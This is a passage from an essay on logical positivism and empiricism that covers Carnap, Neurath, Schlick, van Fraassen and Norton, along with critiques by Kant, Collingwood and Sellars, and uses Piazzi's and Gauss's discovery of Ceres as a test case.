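Carnap then defined other minds in terms of bodies, since people learn what others feel from their faces, voices and gestures. He defined culture last, tracing a society's religion, for example, to its members' thoughts and feelings and to their documents and buildings.

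Quine objected in 1951 that the translation fails at the level of physical things. Carnap's rules guide people in deciding which colour is at which point, but he never defined "is at" in terms of experience, so nobody can eliminate the phrase. More detail would not help, because the rules choose the world with the least change that fits all of a person's experiences together. Something he sees tomorrow may therefore change which colours the rules assign to the stairs as they were yesterday. Phenomenalism needs each sentence about the stairs to correspond to its own set of experiences, and under these rules none does. Carnap had already conceded that definitions alone were not enough.

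Quine read the *Aufbau* as an attempt to reduce the world to private sensations, but Carnap did not believe that only his own mind was real. He said one could equally build the system on subatomic particles, and that he had started from experience because people learn about everything else through it. Norton suspects that Carnap also wanted to rule out error. Since 1987 the philosopher Michael Friedman has argued that the book is mainly about how knowledge can be objective if each person starts from private experience.

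Carnap's answer was that science describes only structure. He illustrated this with an unlabelled railway map. By counting the lines that meet at each junction and the stations between junctions, a traveller could work out which dot stands for which city. People can share a pattern of this kind, though they cannot share their sensations of red. Friedman's reading explains why the railway map is in the book, but it does not make the translation work. Carnap also tried to define his basic relation in purely logical terms. This failed because someone still has to specify which relation is meant, just as someone has to say that the map shows railways.

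### The two geographers

In the same year as the *Aufbau*, Carnap imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They come back with the same answer, and if there is a mountain, they also agree about its position, shape and height. They disagree only when they turn to philosophy. The realist says that the mountain, besides having the properties they measured, is real. The idealist says that only their perceptions of it are real. Neither suggests an experiment that would support his side, and Carnap concluded that neither claim is true or false.

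The Circle therefore did not claim that the mountain is only a bundle of sensations. Carnap later called that a pseudo-thesis too, and blamed idealists and the older positivists for it. In the Circle's manifesto, *The Scientific Conception of the World*, Hahn, Neurath and Carnap (1929) wrote that something is real through being "incorporated into the total structure of experience". In that sense the mountain is real and Jupiter in his cloud is not. Carnap suspected that the realist wanted to express a feeling, such as the sense that the mountain is strange and resists his will.

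A realist can reply that the mountain explains why both geographers measured the same height, much as molecules explain why Perrin's different methods gave the same number. Carnap would answer that the idealist expects the same agreement. But the idealist has more trouble saying why he expects it, especially if he is a solipsist, since he then has to treat his colleague as one of his own perceptions. Carnap's story requires two people with separate reports of one mountain, but the *Aufbau* starts with only one person.

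### What goes in the notebook

In the early 1930s the Circle argued about these reports, which they called protocol sentences after the records that scientists keep of their observations. Carnap at first thought that each person's protocols were in a private language, that they recorded experience without interpreting it, and that they needed no checking.

Neurath attacked this in *Protocol Sentences* (1932). He held that "now red circle" was not a complete protocol, because a report has to name the person who makes it. A complete one would be Otto's note at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, perceived by Otto. The nesting is clumsy, but it separates different ways a report can go wrong. Otto might have hallucinated the table, or he might have thought "bird" and written "table" as a joke.

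Neurath then imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand he writes that there was nothing in the room but a table, and with his right that there was nothing in it but a bird. Scientists cannot accept both protocols, so they must discard at least one. It does not help Kalon that the protocols are his own. Neurath pointed out that Robinson Crusoe, to compare today's notes with yesterday's, has to read yesterday's as he would read notes written by Friday. He pictured science as a sorting machine. People feed in reports, and a bell rings when one contradicts the rest. They must then replace the report or rebuild the machine. In a more famous image, he compared scientists to sailors who have to repair their ship at sea and can never take it into dry dock.

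Schlick, in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), thought that this gave up what made empiricism worth having. If agreement among sentences is all that matters, a consistent fairy tale is as good as a history book. He looked for a fixed point in what a person notices at the moment of noticing it. But he admitted that every statement in science is open to doubt. His fixed points last only a moment, and once someone writes one down it becomes a report like Otto's.

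Neurath was right that any record can be corrected, as the Kalon example shows. But consistency is not enough to establish truth, as Schlick rightly argued, because a machine stocked with fairy tales would signal a contradiction at the first true report. Neurath did want scientists to feed in what observers say, but consistency alone does not require this. His protocols also mention persons, clocks and rooms, so they already assume a lasting public world.

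Carnap gave way gradually. Late in 1932 he agreed that it was more convenient for science to begin with public physical reports, although he still allowed private ones. A few years later he described a language of private experience as "suitable for soliloquy only". By then the Circle had largely given up the private starting point of the *Aufbau* and treated the choice between starting points as a matter of convenience.

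### Against obscurity

The Circle's members thought they were clearing away "the metaphysical and theological debris of millennia", as Hahn and colleagues put it in the manifesto. When somebody declared that there is a God, or that the unconscious is the basis of the world, they proposed to ask what he meant before asking whether he was right. They did not despise the feelings behind such statements, but thought that poetry and music expressed them better. The positivists blamed Hegel when readers could not understand him. Reichenbach described a student who reads Hegel's claim that reason is infinite power, blames himself for not understanding it, and works at it until it seems obvious.

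Carnap's best-known target was Martin Heidegger, who said in a 1929 lecture that "The Nothing itself nothings." In modern logic, "Nothing is outside" denies that anything is outside, although "nothing" looks like a name. Heidegger mistakenly treated the word as a name and then asked what the thing it named was like.

The movement was also political. The Circle ran public lectures through the Ernst Mach Society, which it helped found in 1928. Hahn and colleagues linked the revival of metaphysics to groups clinging to the old social order. They wanted historians to write about groups of individuals rather than a "folk spirit", the kind of idea nationalists were then using to support racism. Godfrey-Smith calls the movement a plea for Enlightenment values against mysticism and nationalism, and notes that Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933.

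The verification principle was of some use against the idea of a folk spirit, which nobody could observe. It was much less useful against claims about race, many of which were testable and false. The ordinary demand for evidence was enough to reject those. Not everyone in the Circle wanted a political movement. Schlick disliked the manifesto, and its authors expected some colleagues to prefer living "on the icy slopes of logic".

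The authorities closed the Ernst Mach Society early in 1934, and Neurath fled to Holland. Carnap left for the United States in 1935. In 1936 a deranged former student shot Schlick dead as he entered the university. Ayer recalled in his anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959) that obituaries in the government press almost implied that logical positivists deserved to be murdered by their pupils. A few members went on meeting in Vienna for another two years.

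## Three milder empiricisms: Carnap, van Fraassen and Norton

By 1934 Carnap no longer wanted to tell people what they may not say. Mathematicians were then arguing about whether a proof can show that a number exists without giving any way to find it, and each side accused the other of reasoning badly. Carnap thought neither was wrong. In *The Logical Syntax of Language*, published that year, he wrote that there are no morals in logic, and that people may build whatever language they like if they state its rules clearly. He called this the principle of tolerance.

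Anyone who adopts the principle has to give up the idea that there is one correct language for describing the world. Van Fraassen gave up the Circle's claims about meaning instead, and Norton gives up the idea that people learn nothing from experience except its own content. All three still put observation ahead of any other way of settling factual questions, but disagree about what observation entitles people to believe.

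### Carnap's two kinds of question

Empiricists have long been uneasy about numbers because numbers cannot be observed, yet physicists cannot do without them. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) compared a physicist who uses numbers while doubting that they exist to a man who breaks during the week the moral principles he professes on Sundays. He thought the physicist need not feel guilty, because the doubt came from confusing two questions.

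People who want to talk about a new kind of thing need new words and rules for using them. Carnap called such a system a framework. The framework of numbers contains numerals, sentences such as "five is a number", words such as "odd" and "plus", and phrases such as "for every number n". Once people have a framework, they can ask internal questions, which they answer by following its rules. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, and a little calculation shows that 101 is one. "Are there numbers?" can be an internal question too, but then the answer is trivially yes, since five is a number.

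Philosophers who write at length about whether numbers exist want to know whether the whole system of numbers is real before anyone adopts the framework. Carnap called this an external question. He imagined a philosopher who believes in numbers as real entities and an opponent who denies them, and he could not think of any evidence that both would accept as relevant. Until they could name some, he regarded their question as a pseudo-question.

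He said the same about physical things. "Did King Arthur actually live?" is an internal question, which historians try to answer from evidence. Deciding that he was real means finding a place for him in space and time that fits with everything else they count as real. The mountain that Carnap's two geographers measured is real in this sense. "Is the world of things as a whole real?" is an external question, to which realists say yes and idealists say no.

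In 1928 Carnap thought that such people were expressing a feeling. By 1950 he suspected that they had in mind the practical question of whether to keep talking about lasting things at all. People could instead choose to talk only about their sensations, or not to talk at all. They learn the language of things as children, so they hardly notice that they have a choice.

Experience does influence such choices, though some more than others, as two of Carnap's examples from physics show. Physicists describe positions with real numbers, which include numbers such as √2 that no fraction equals. Every measurement gives a fraction, so no experiment could conflict with a physics that used only fractions. But such a physics would have no number for the length of the diagonal of a square with sides one metre long, and its mathematics would be very complicated, so physicists use the real numbers for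 convenience. Observation matters more to the choice between three and four spatial coordinates. If people at a séance reliably saw a ball leave a sealed box, Carnap wrote, it might seem advisable to use four, since in four dimensions a ball can leave a closed box without passing through its sides.

Carnap agreed that the language of things works extremely well, and that this is a fact about our experiences. But he thought its success was only a reason to keep using the language, not evidence that things are real. A realist will object that people whose map gets them through every journey normally conclude that the country is something like the map. Carnap would answer that "things are real" predicts nothing beyond what "talk of things works" already predicts, so there is nothing more for the evidence to support. This answer relies on the verification principle, which by then he offered only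 as a proposal, and a realist who declines the proposal can go on asking the external question.

Tolerance would let a believer set up a framework for angels in which "there are angels" is as trivially true as "there are numbers", though the Circle had wanted to keep such talk out. Carnap had part of an answer, because he classed myths and superstitions as false or dubious internal statements. People who claim that an angel appeared in a certain field on a certain night are already using the framework of things, and they need the usual evidence. If the angels have no connection with anything observable, Carnap would have to allow the new framework, but he expected people to drop forms of speech that have no use. This is much gentler than his treatment of Jupiter in the cloud, since he can tell a believer who states the rules of his language only that it is useless.

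Quine rejected this distinction because he saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it, just as he saw none between analytic and synthetic statements. Carnap's example of the ball supports Quine. If an escaping ball would be a reason to adopt four coordinates, then choosing three looks very much like believing that space has three dimensions, a belief that observation could overturn.

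Philosophers have mostly sided with Quine, but Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms do not affect Carnap's central points. Philosophers have also not settled what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's suggestion that a framework is just a natural language such as English. Opponents of positivism suspect that a choice of framework conceals the metaphysics that Carnap hoped to avoid.

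### Van Fraassen: acceptance without belief

Carnap was willing to say that electrons exist, but he thought it made no sense to ask, beyond that, whether they are real. Van Fraassen thought the question did make sense. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that theories should be taken literally, so a theory about electrons is true only if there are electrons. But he did not think that a scientist has to believe the theory.

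Van Fraassen opposed scientific realism. As he described it, realism holds that science aims at a literally true story about the world, and that to accept a theory is to believe that it is true. His alternative, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which roughly means right about everything observable. To accept a theory is to believe only this much about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), many people credit him with making opposition to scientific realism respectable again.

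Accepting a theory also involves committing to use it. A chemist who accepts atomic theory plans her experiments in terms of atoms, explains her results by them, and talks just like a colleague who believes in them. They would differ only if someone asked whether atoms exist. Norton illustrates the idea with mass. Physicists' theories allow a body to have a mass of exactly √2 kilograms, although any scale will give a fraction such as 1.414. Carnap would say that physicists chose this way of talking for its convenience. On van Fraassen's view, the theory does claim that such masses are possible, but the physicist need not believe that claim.

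Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, past and future, including the lives of extinct animals and events that nobody will ever witness. Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, argue that the seemingly more modest policy of believing only that a theory fits what people actually observe would make nonsense of science. If scientists wanted only to match actual observations, they would have no scientific reason to create a phenomenon that nobody had observed before, and good scientists do this all the time.

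So a great deal depends on what counts as observable. Van Fraassen's rough guide is that something is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. Phobos, a moon of Mars, is observable because someone close enough would see it. Flying horses are observable even though none exist, but the number seventeen is not. Bacteria are not observable either, because people need microscopes to detect them. Van Fraassen thinks a microscope produces an image that people can see much as they see a rainbow, without having to believe there is a coloured arch in the sky. He is agnostic about whether the image is of a real bacterium.

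Critics found this boundary arbitrary. Grover Maxwell had pointed out in 1962 that one can look through a windowpane, then spectacles, then binoculars, then a weak microscope, then a strong one, with no natural place to draw the line. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids with an electron microscope built into the left eye, who could see viruses. Van Fraassen answered that "observable" means observable by us, and that if we came to count such creatures as members of our own community, we would have to change our beliefs.

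Maxwell's series is a weak objection, since a distinction can be useful without an exact boundary, as the distinction between bald men and others is. But Churchland's humanoids are a real problem, because it is very strange that what people should believe about viruses could depend on whom they decide to count as one of themselves.

James Ladyman raised a different objection in *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism* (2000). Nobody has ever been near Phobos, so to call it observable is to say that somebody who went there would see it. Van Fraassen had denied that such claims are objectively true or false, because he thought that empiricists should believe only in what actually happens, not in facts about what might have happened instead. But he also needed Phobos's observability to be an objective fact. Ladyman argued that van Fraassen could not have both, and that his position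 was untenable because it required belief in the kind of unobservable fact it was meant to avoid.

Monton and van Fraassen answer with an ordinary remark, "If you had looked in that drawer you would have seen the letter". The speaker says this because the letter is in the drawer, and takes it for granted that eyes and light work as usual. Others may take different things for granted. A soldier asked whether a bomb would have exploded if he had pulled the pin might say no, because he would never have pulled it without disarming the bomb first. So whether such a remark is true depends on what the speaker holds fixed, which is why van Fraassen had denied that such remarks are objectively true. But the letter is in the drawer whatever anybody holds fixed. They argue that Phobos is likewise observable because of plain facts about Phobos and human beings.

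Their best example is research funded by the Canadian armed forces, in which a neighbour of van Fraassen's tried to find out which gun flashes people can see at night from within rifle range. He could expect the answer to depend on how long and how bright a flash is, how humid the air is and how much other light there is. He did not need to describe other possible worlds, but his answer had to cover more than the flashes people had seen, since a flash can be visible even if nobody is looking.

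Ladyman (2004) replied in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Metaphysics*. The example of the flashes seems to answer his original objection, but only if the researcher may reason from the flashes people watched to others that nobody saw. That is ordinary induction, which van Fraassen has trouble with. Anyone who believes a theory is empirically adequate has a belief about countless events nobody has checked. If evidence cannot support a belief in electrons because electrons lie beyond what people have observed, it is not obvious how evidence can support a belief about an unobserved stone.

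In 1980 van Fraassen called it "quite unacceptable" to conclude that evidence never supports anything beyond itself. Norton shows that he later moved closer to that conclusion. In 1985 he called inductive logic "a make-believe theory", and in 2007 he wrote that there is "no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond our evidence". By then he described empiricism as a stance that includes admiration for how scientists inquire but not much deference to their conclusions. Norton thinks "constructive skepticism" would be a better name, and wonders what there is to admire in scientific inquiry if not its successes.

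Norton writes as if constructive empiricists had to suspend belief in whatever they cannot observe. But Monton and van Fraassen say that constructive empiricists may believe in electrons, and deny only that science requires this belief. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that science may have other aims besides empirical adequacy, as long as truth about the unobservable is not one of them.

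### Norton's small-e empiricism

Norton used to dislike empiricism, because the version he knew was van Fraassen's. He changed his mind when he noticed that scientists call their work empirical without sharing any of van Fraassen's scepticism. He uses "Big-E Empiricism" for any version that limits what people can learn to the content of experience, and "small-e empiricism" for his own, which drops that limit. He holds that experience supports the truth of scientists' claims about the world through induction, and that nothing else can.

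Norton also has a wider idea of what experience is. An earthquake's vibrations shake both a resident and the pen of a seismograph. Norton thinks both are sources of knowledge because an unbroken physical process connects each of them to the earthquake. Human sense organs add no special authority. The seismograph is the better source, because it is more sensitive and leaves a lasting record. Gravitational waves from colliding black holes reach detectors such as LIGO in the same way, although no human can feel them.

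In 1964 and 1965 the American radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found that their antenna in New Jersey was picking up microwaves they could not explain. The noise was about 3.5 degrees Celsius warmer than they expected. It was the same in every direction and did not change with the seasons. Physicists took decades to establish that it was radiation left over from the big bang. Norton says the scientific problem was whether the measurement was accurate and what it supported, not whether Penzias and Wilson were right to see the walls of their antenna as grey.

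Experience therefore has stages. An astronomer who sees light and dark patches on a photograph infers that there was a light at a certain place in the sky. From many such positions she infers that a massive body is moving there under gravity. Some of these stages are nearer to the body than others, but Norton does not need to say where observation stops and theory begins, so Maxwell's series of lenses is not a problem for him.

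If a result looks wrong, scientists can go back and check each stage. In 2011 physicists working with CERN seemed to have found neutrinos that travelled faster than light. They checked their equipment step by step and found a badly connected cable. Norton admits that this works only if somebody kept good records, which is why so many reports of unidentified flying objects remain unresolved.

Norton gives another argument against Big-E Empiricism, about a man who says he has seen a perpetual motion machine. Big-E Empiricists can point out that all earlier machines failed, but this doesn't contradict the man's report. Norton can infer from the failures that energy is always conserved, and reject the report because it conflicts with that law. The argument is less decisive than it looks, because machines are observable, so a constructive empiricist may also believe that none will ever run for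 ever. To justify that belief, the constructive empiricist needs to be entitled to generalise from past failures. The argument therefore works against van Fraassen's later scepticism about induction more than against his boundary between the observable and the unobservable.

Norton has to defend induction himself, which he does by denying that it has universal rules. On his account, particular facts about a subject justify inductive inferences about it. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of an element can be confident about other samples because she knows that samples of an element are alike. She cannot make the same inference about candle wax, which is a mixture that varies. She learned that elements are uniform from other inductions, which relied on further facts. Norton accepts this and argues that in a mature science the results support one another.

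Hume would have asked what supports Norton's network as a whole. Schlick's complaint about consistent fairy tales also applies to it, but only up to a point, because scientists keep adding results that might not fit, as the neutrino results did not. Norton thinks that anyone who still demands a guarantee is asking for a certainty that induction was never meant to provide.

Norton's claim that only experience can support beliefs about the world is harder to prove, and he relies mostly on history. People have claimed to learn about the world by pure insight, innate ideas or revelation, but he says these methods succeed only with results already established by experience. In *Against Metaphysics* (2026), he recalls that Newton ruled out in advance that gravity could act directly across empty space. In the nineteenth century, the evidence strongly suggested that it did.

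His objection to metaphysics, in the same chapter, is much milder than the Circle's. He thinks "God exists" is clear enough to have a meaning, and that an account of meaning that denies this is wrong. In his view, metaphysicians fail because without experience they have only logical consistency to guide them, and far too many stories are consistent. He would even accept the abstract forces that Comte rejected, and the absolute space that Mach rejected, if there were good evidence for them. He also warns against declaring things unknowable too early. Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the sun. Within a few decades, astronomers found an unknown line in the spectrum of sunlight, which turned out to come from helium, an element that nobody had yet found on earth.

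Norton's small-e empiricism starts from reports of the kind that scientists publish, and he leaves to specialists the question of how people get from private sensations to such reports. This is sensible for a philosopher of science. But Hume's doubt about the stairs concerns that step, so small-e empiricism does not remove it.

### Three views of atoms

These positions differ more clearly in how they treat Perrin's evidence for molecules than in their slogans. For Carnap, "Are there atoms?" is an internal question, like whether King Arthur existed. A yes needs empirical evidence, and the agreement between Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number is evidence of the right kind. So Carnap, unlike Mach, says that atoms exist, and refuses only to say that this makes realism true.

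Norton says that atoms exist and means by this what a realist means. Perrin's results strongly support the claim, and Norton thinks it irrational to ignore strong support merely because it could conceivably mislead.

Van Fraassen would let a scientist accept the atomic theory and remain agnostic about atoms. The agnosticism has to extend to Perrin's grains of resin, which were less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, because van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can see without instruments. A constructive empiricist who believes no more than she has to will believe that Perrin saw certain dots through the eyepiece, and that anyone who repeats his work will see similar ones. Modern microscope images of single atoms will not change her mind, since she can accept that the images exist without believing that they show atoms.

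Realists think it would be a miracle for so many methods to agree on one number if there were no molecules. Van Fraassen had a clever answer to such arguments. Scientific theories, he wrote, live in "a jungle red in tooth and claw", and only the successful ones survive, so it is no miracle that the theories we have are successful. This explains why scientists no longer hold failed theories, but not why a theory that survived earlier tests passes a new one, as when calculations from the blueness of the sky give the same number as those from a drop of resin. Van Fraassen can reply that empiricists need not answer every demand for an explanation.

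Norton takes a better way to think about atoms from Reichenbach, who in 1938 described people living inside a cube with translucent walls. Birds fly outside, and mirrors throw the shadow of each bird onto two of the walls. The people can never see a bird, but they notice that the shadows come in pairs that move together. A strict positivist would say that "one bird casts both shadows" means only that the shadows match. Reichenbach thought it means more, and that the matching makes it probable that there are birds. He believed physicists had discovered atoms in a similar way.

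Constructive empiricists, unlike strict positivists, can agree with Reichenbach about the birds. Anyone outside the cube would see the birds, so they are observable, and whoever accepts the theory has to believe in them. But if the shadows came from things too small for anyone to see, the same people with the same evidence could accept the theory and remain agnostic about those things. No observation could show van Fraassen to be wrong about this, because the realist and the agnostic expect to see the same things. But he needs to explain why a thing's size should affect how much the evidence for it requires us to believe, and his main reason is that scientists can do their work without the extra belief.

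## The opposing view: interpreting observations already takes metaphysics

Carnap, van Fraassen and Norton disagree about how much people may believe on the strength of their observations, but all three begin with observations. Opponents of positivism think that the trouble starts earlier. Someone who treats a mark in a notebook as evidence has already made assumptions about objects, persistence, time, causes and whoever made the mark. Together these assumptions form an interpretive structure, which the opponents regard as metaphysics. They argue in five steps:

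1. People learn nothing about the world from a record or a formula until they settle what it is a record of, or what it describes.
2. They cannot settle this just by observing, because another observation only gives them another record to interpret.
3. They cannot prove it by logic or mathematics either, because anyone can deny it without contradiction.
4. Positivists accept nothing as knowledge except observations and the logic and mathematics that organise them.
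5. So positivists who learn anything about the world rely on claims of a kind they forbid.

The discovery of Ceres, the first asteroid found, is a good test of this view because astronomers in 1801 were unsure what they had recorded.

### The lost planet

On 1 January 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, a priest who ran the observatory at Palermo, was measuring stars for a catalogue. According to Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, in *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*, he usually measured each star on at least four nights. That evening he recorded a faint star in Taurus, and by the next night it had moved. At first he suspected a mistake, but by 4 January he was sure that the star was new. Clouds then covered the sky for five nights. By 23 January he had seen it on fourteen nights. It had drifted west until the 11th, then turned back, and now stood almost exactly as far east as on the first night,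 but a degree further north. Piazzi told the press that he had found a comet, but he wrote to his friend Barnaba Oriani that it might be "something better than a comet".

After 11 February, Piazzi lost Ceres in the glare of the sun. Foderà Serio and colleagues count 21 sightings, while other accounts give 24. The German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun* (1809) that Ceres moved only three degrees in the 41 days of observation, about six times the width of the full moon. Rutgers' *Gauss and Ceres* gives nine degrees. Both figures are right, because three degrees is how far Ceres moved across the sky as seen from the earth, which was also moving, and nine is how far it travelled around the sun. Ceres takes about 1,680 days to orbit the sun, and 41/1,680 of a full circle is 8.8 degrees.

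Astronomers looked for the planet in August, using an orbit that a colleague had worked out, and did not find it. In October Gauss computed a different one. He later described his method as working "without any hypothetical assumption", meaning that he had not assumed the orbit was a circle, as astronomers had done for Uranus, or a parabola, as they did for comets. But he did assume Newton's theory of gravitation, which implies that the path is an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola with the sun at one focus. Six numbers determine such an orbit: two for its size and shape, three for its orientation in space, and one for where the body is at a given time. A sighting gives a direction but not a distance, which is only two numbers, so Gauss needed at least three sightings. He then repeated the calculation with other sets of three and combined the results, according to ThatsMaths' *Gauss Predicts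 the Orbit of Ceres* (2021).

On 7 December the astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach, who directed an observatory near Gotha, pointed his telescope where Gauss had calculated Ceres would be. He noted many stars that were in no catalogue, and then the weather turned bad. On 18 December he wrote to Oriani that nobody had found anything yet. One of his unknown stars was Ceres, but he realised this only on 31 December, when he looked again and saw that it had moved. *Die Wiederauffindung der Ceres 1801* (Brosche 2002) gives the same dates and adds that the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers found Ceres independently on 1 and 2 January. Von Zach had observed Ceres more than three weeks before he knew it, which strongly supports the first step of the argument.

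### What Gauss took for granted

Gauss assumed that Piazzi's dots were sightings of one body. Three sightings of three different stars would also have given him six numbers, and his calculation might well have produced an orbit for a planet that did not exist. It was not absurd to think that there might be several bodies, and Olbers did find a second small planet, Pallas, in March 1802.

He also assumed that Ceres continued to exist while nobody could see it, both on the five cloudy nights in January and during the 299 days between Piazzi's last sighting and 7 December. An orbit gives the body a position at every moment, whether or not anybody is looking.

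Gauss also needed a single time. Piazzi used a clock in Palermo and von Zach used one in Germany, and Gauss treated both as measuring the same *t* in Newton's laws. Einstein later showed that no single time is right for everybody, but for the earth and Ceres the discrepancy is less than a second over all of 1801.

Finally, Gauss trusted Piazzi's log, which not everybody did. Piazzi had kept most of his measurements to himself for months, and von Zach complained that the positions he had sent to Oriani and to the Berlin astronomer Johann Bode were wrong by at least half a degree. Piazzi then issued a revised set. The French astronomer Jérôme Lalande wrote that this was why he did not believe in the planet.

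One can deny any of these assumptions without contradiction, so the argument is right that they are not theorems. It is much less clear that observation cannot settle them. Gauss needed only three sightings to fix an orbit, which left at least eighteen others that might not have fit it. If the dots had been different stars, or if Piazzi had made them up, finding a faint star near the predicted place ten months later would have been a remarkable coincidence. Astronomers tested whether there was one body, and whether Piazzi was reliable, as they would test any other claim. But they could not test everything at once. When von Zach concluded that his stars of 7 and 31 December were the same, he was relying on his own notes and clock.

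Observation cannot help in the same way with the more general assumption that things exist when nobody perceives them. If Ceres had ceased to exist whenever nobody was looking and come back wherever Gauss's ellipse required, astronomers would have seen exactly what they did see. Someone in a place with clear skies could have checked on Ceres during Piazzi's cloudy nights, but nobody can observe it while it is unobserved. Hume met the same difficulty when the porter came up the stairs. The argument is therefore weak for particular assumptions about Ceres but much stronger for the general assumptions behind them.

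### Kant: what makes experience possible

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant examined the general assumptions needed to interpret observations. He started from the fact that perceptions always come one after another, whatever they are perceptions of. A man who looks over a house sees the roof and then the ground floor, although both are there all the time, and he could have looked in the opposite order. When he watches a ship drift downstream, he sees it first higher up and then lower down, and he could not have reversed the order. Yet in both cases he has only a series of perceptions. Kant argued that to perceive the drifting as an event, the man must assume that a rule fixes its order, so that something earlier determines what comes next. He must also assume that something lasts through the change, or he would have only one perception replacing another.

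On his second night, Piazzi had to decide whether the difference between his two measurements came from him or from the star. He could not do so without assuming that fixed stars stay put and that instruments do not shift without a cause. Kant concluded that people do not learn from experience that events have causes and that something lasts through change, because without these principles they would have no experience of objects at all.

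This is metaphysics in the sense of synthetic knowledge that does not come from observation, not the metaphysics of Bradley's Absolute. Kant thought the principles apply only within possible experience, and he rejected proofs about God and the soul for going beyond it. He is therefore closer to the positivists than their attacks on him suggest.

Kant's argument has a more general fault than his mistake about Euclid's geometry. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud pointed out that an argument like Kant's shows at most that people must *believe* that things last, not that they do. To show that things do last, Kant's defender could add that talk of lasting things makes sense only if people can sometimes tell whether things last. But that is a version of the verification principle, so an opponent of positivism can hardly use it.

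### Collingwood against Ayer

The English philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood accepted that such principles change, and gave up trying to prove them. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), he held that every statement answers a question and that every question presupposes something. Someone who asks what a thing is for presupposes that it is for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006, revised January 2026) illustrates his main distinction with a doctor who prescribes aspirin to make a patient sweat. She presupposes that aspirin has this effect, which research could disprove. She also presupposes that illnesses have causes that people can produce or prevent, and she could not practise medicine without presupposing this.

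Collingwood called a supposition of this second sort an absolute presupposition. He thought that it is neither true nor false, because it never answers a question, and that asking for evidence for it is nonsense. He answered Hume on induction in the same way, arguing that scientists presuppose that nature is uniform, so nobody needs to justify it. He treated metaphysics as a branch of history that finds out what people presupposed and when. In his account, Newton's followers presupposed that some events have causes, Kant's followers that all events do, and modern physicists that none do.

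The book was partly an attack on Ayer. Collingwood reduced Ayer's argument to two premises, that any statement people cannot verify by observed facts is a pseudo-statement, and that they cannot verify metaphysical statements by observed facts. Ayer's conclusion was that metaphysics is nonsense. Collingwood agreed that nobody can verify absolute presuppositions, but he argued that science depends on them, so Ayer's view would make science nonsense too. He wrote, "Any attack on metaphysics is an attack on the foundations of science."

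Scholars disagree about how much Collingwood conceded to Ayer. Michael Beaney thinks that Collingwood accepted Ayer's premise about verification and objected to the wrong part of the argument. Martin replies in *Collingwood and Logical Positivism* that Collingwood thought the conclusion false and the premise about metaphysics true, at least once properly stated, so he had to reject the premise about verification. Martin seems right, since Collingwood always regarded presuppositions as meaningful.

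Ayer answered Collingwood, without naming him, in the 1946 edition of *Language, Truth and Logic*. He wrote that if science has presuppositions, a philosopher can show that they are logically involved in the use of scientific method or scientific terms, and that the philosopher's own propositions, if true, are usually analytic. This only partly answers the Ceres case. It may well be analytic that if the dots mark an orbit, then one body made them. But to find the planet, von Zach also needed there to be one body, and analysing the word "orbit" could not establish that. The two men never settled the matter. Ayer later recalled that Collingwood had ended a lecture by saying he would give up philosophy if he thought Ayer was right.

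Collingwood was not always fair to positivists. Corfield's notes on *An Essay on Metaphysics* quote him as saying that a logical positivist must find it outrageous to say "there may be things that have never been perceived". Ceres was such a thing in 1800, when a group of German astronomers divided the zodiac among 24 observers to look for it. But Ayer could allow their search, as he allowed mountains on the far side of the moon, because the astronomers knew what it would be like to succeed. In *Why the attempt to bury metaphysics failed*, D'Oro follows Collingwood in charging that positivists merely replaced philosophy with natural science as the form of knowledge without presuppositions. This may be true of Ayer, but Neurath compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, and Carnap held that questions about what exists presuppose a linguistic framework.

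Collingwood's defense of presuppositions against Ayer also has a serious drawback. If presuppositions are neither true nor false, as he claimed, a physicist who wonders whether things really last is asking a nonsense question. Carnap said much the same of people who ask whether the world of things is real.

### Sellars: no report is basic

A positivist may hope to avoid all this by starting from a simpler report than Piazzi's catalogue, such as that there is a speck of light here, now. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that no report is simple in the way this requires. He called the belief that some reports are the "myth of the given".

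Sellars found that this belief rests on three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that someone who has a sensation of red thereby knows, without inference, that something is red. The second is that people don't have to learn to have sensations, and the third is that they do have to learn to recognise that something is red. If the first two were true, nobody would have to learn to recognise red things, so the third would be false.

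He also told a story about John, who works in a tie shop and learned his colour words in daylight. When the shop gets electric light, he mistakes a blue tie for a green one until a friend leads him outside. Afterwards he learns to say indoors that the tie "looks green". He can make this cautious report only because he knows what it is for a tie to *be* green and in what light people can tell, even though the report seems more basic than one about the tie's colour. A beginner could not start with how things look and work up to how they are. In the same way, Piazzi had to know a good deal about eyes, telescopes and stars before he could report only "a speck of light here, now", so his knowledge of stars could not have begun with such reports.

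This is an objection to Schlick's momentary fixed points and the private starting point of the *Aufbau*. It is not yet an argument for metaphysics, because John needs only ordinary knowledge about ties and lamps. Sellars rejected the given without putting another foundation in its place. He wrote that science is rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once", a view close to Neurath's.

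### Quine: no line to cross

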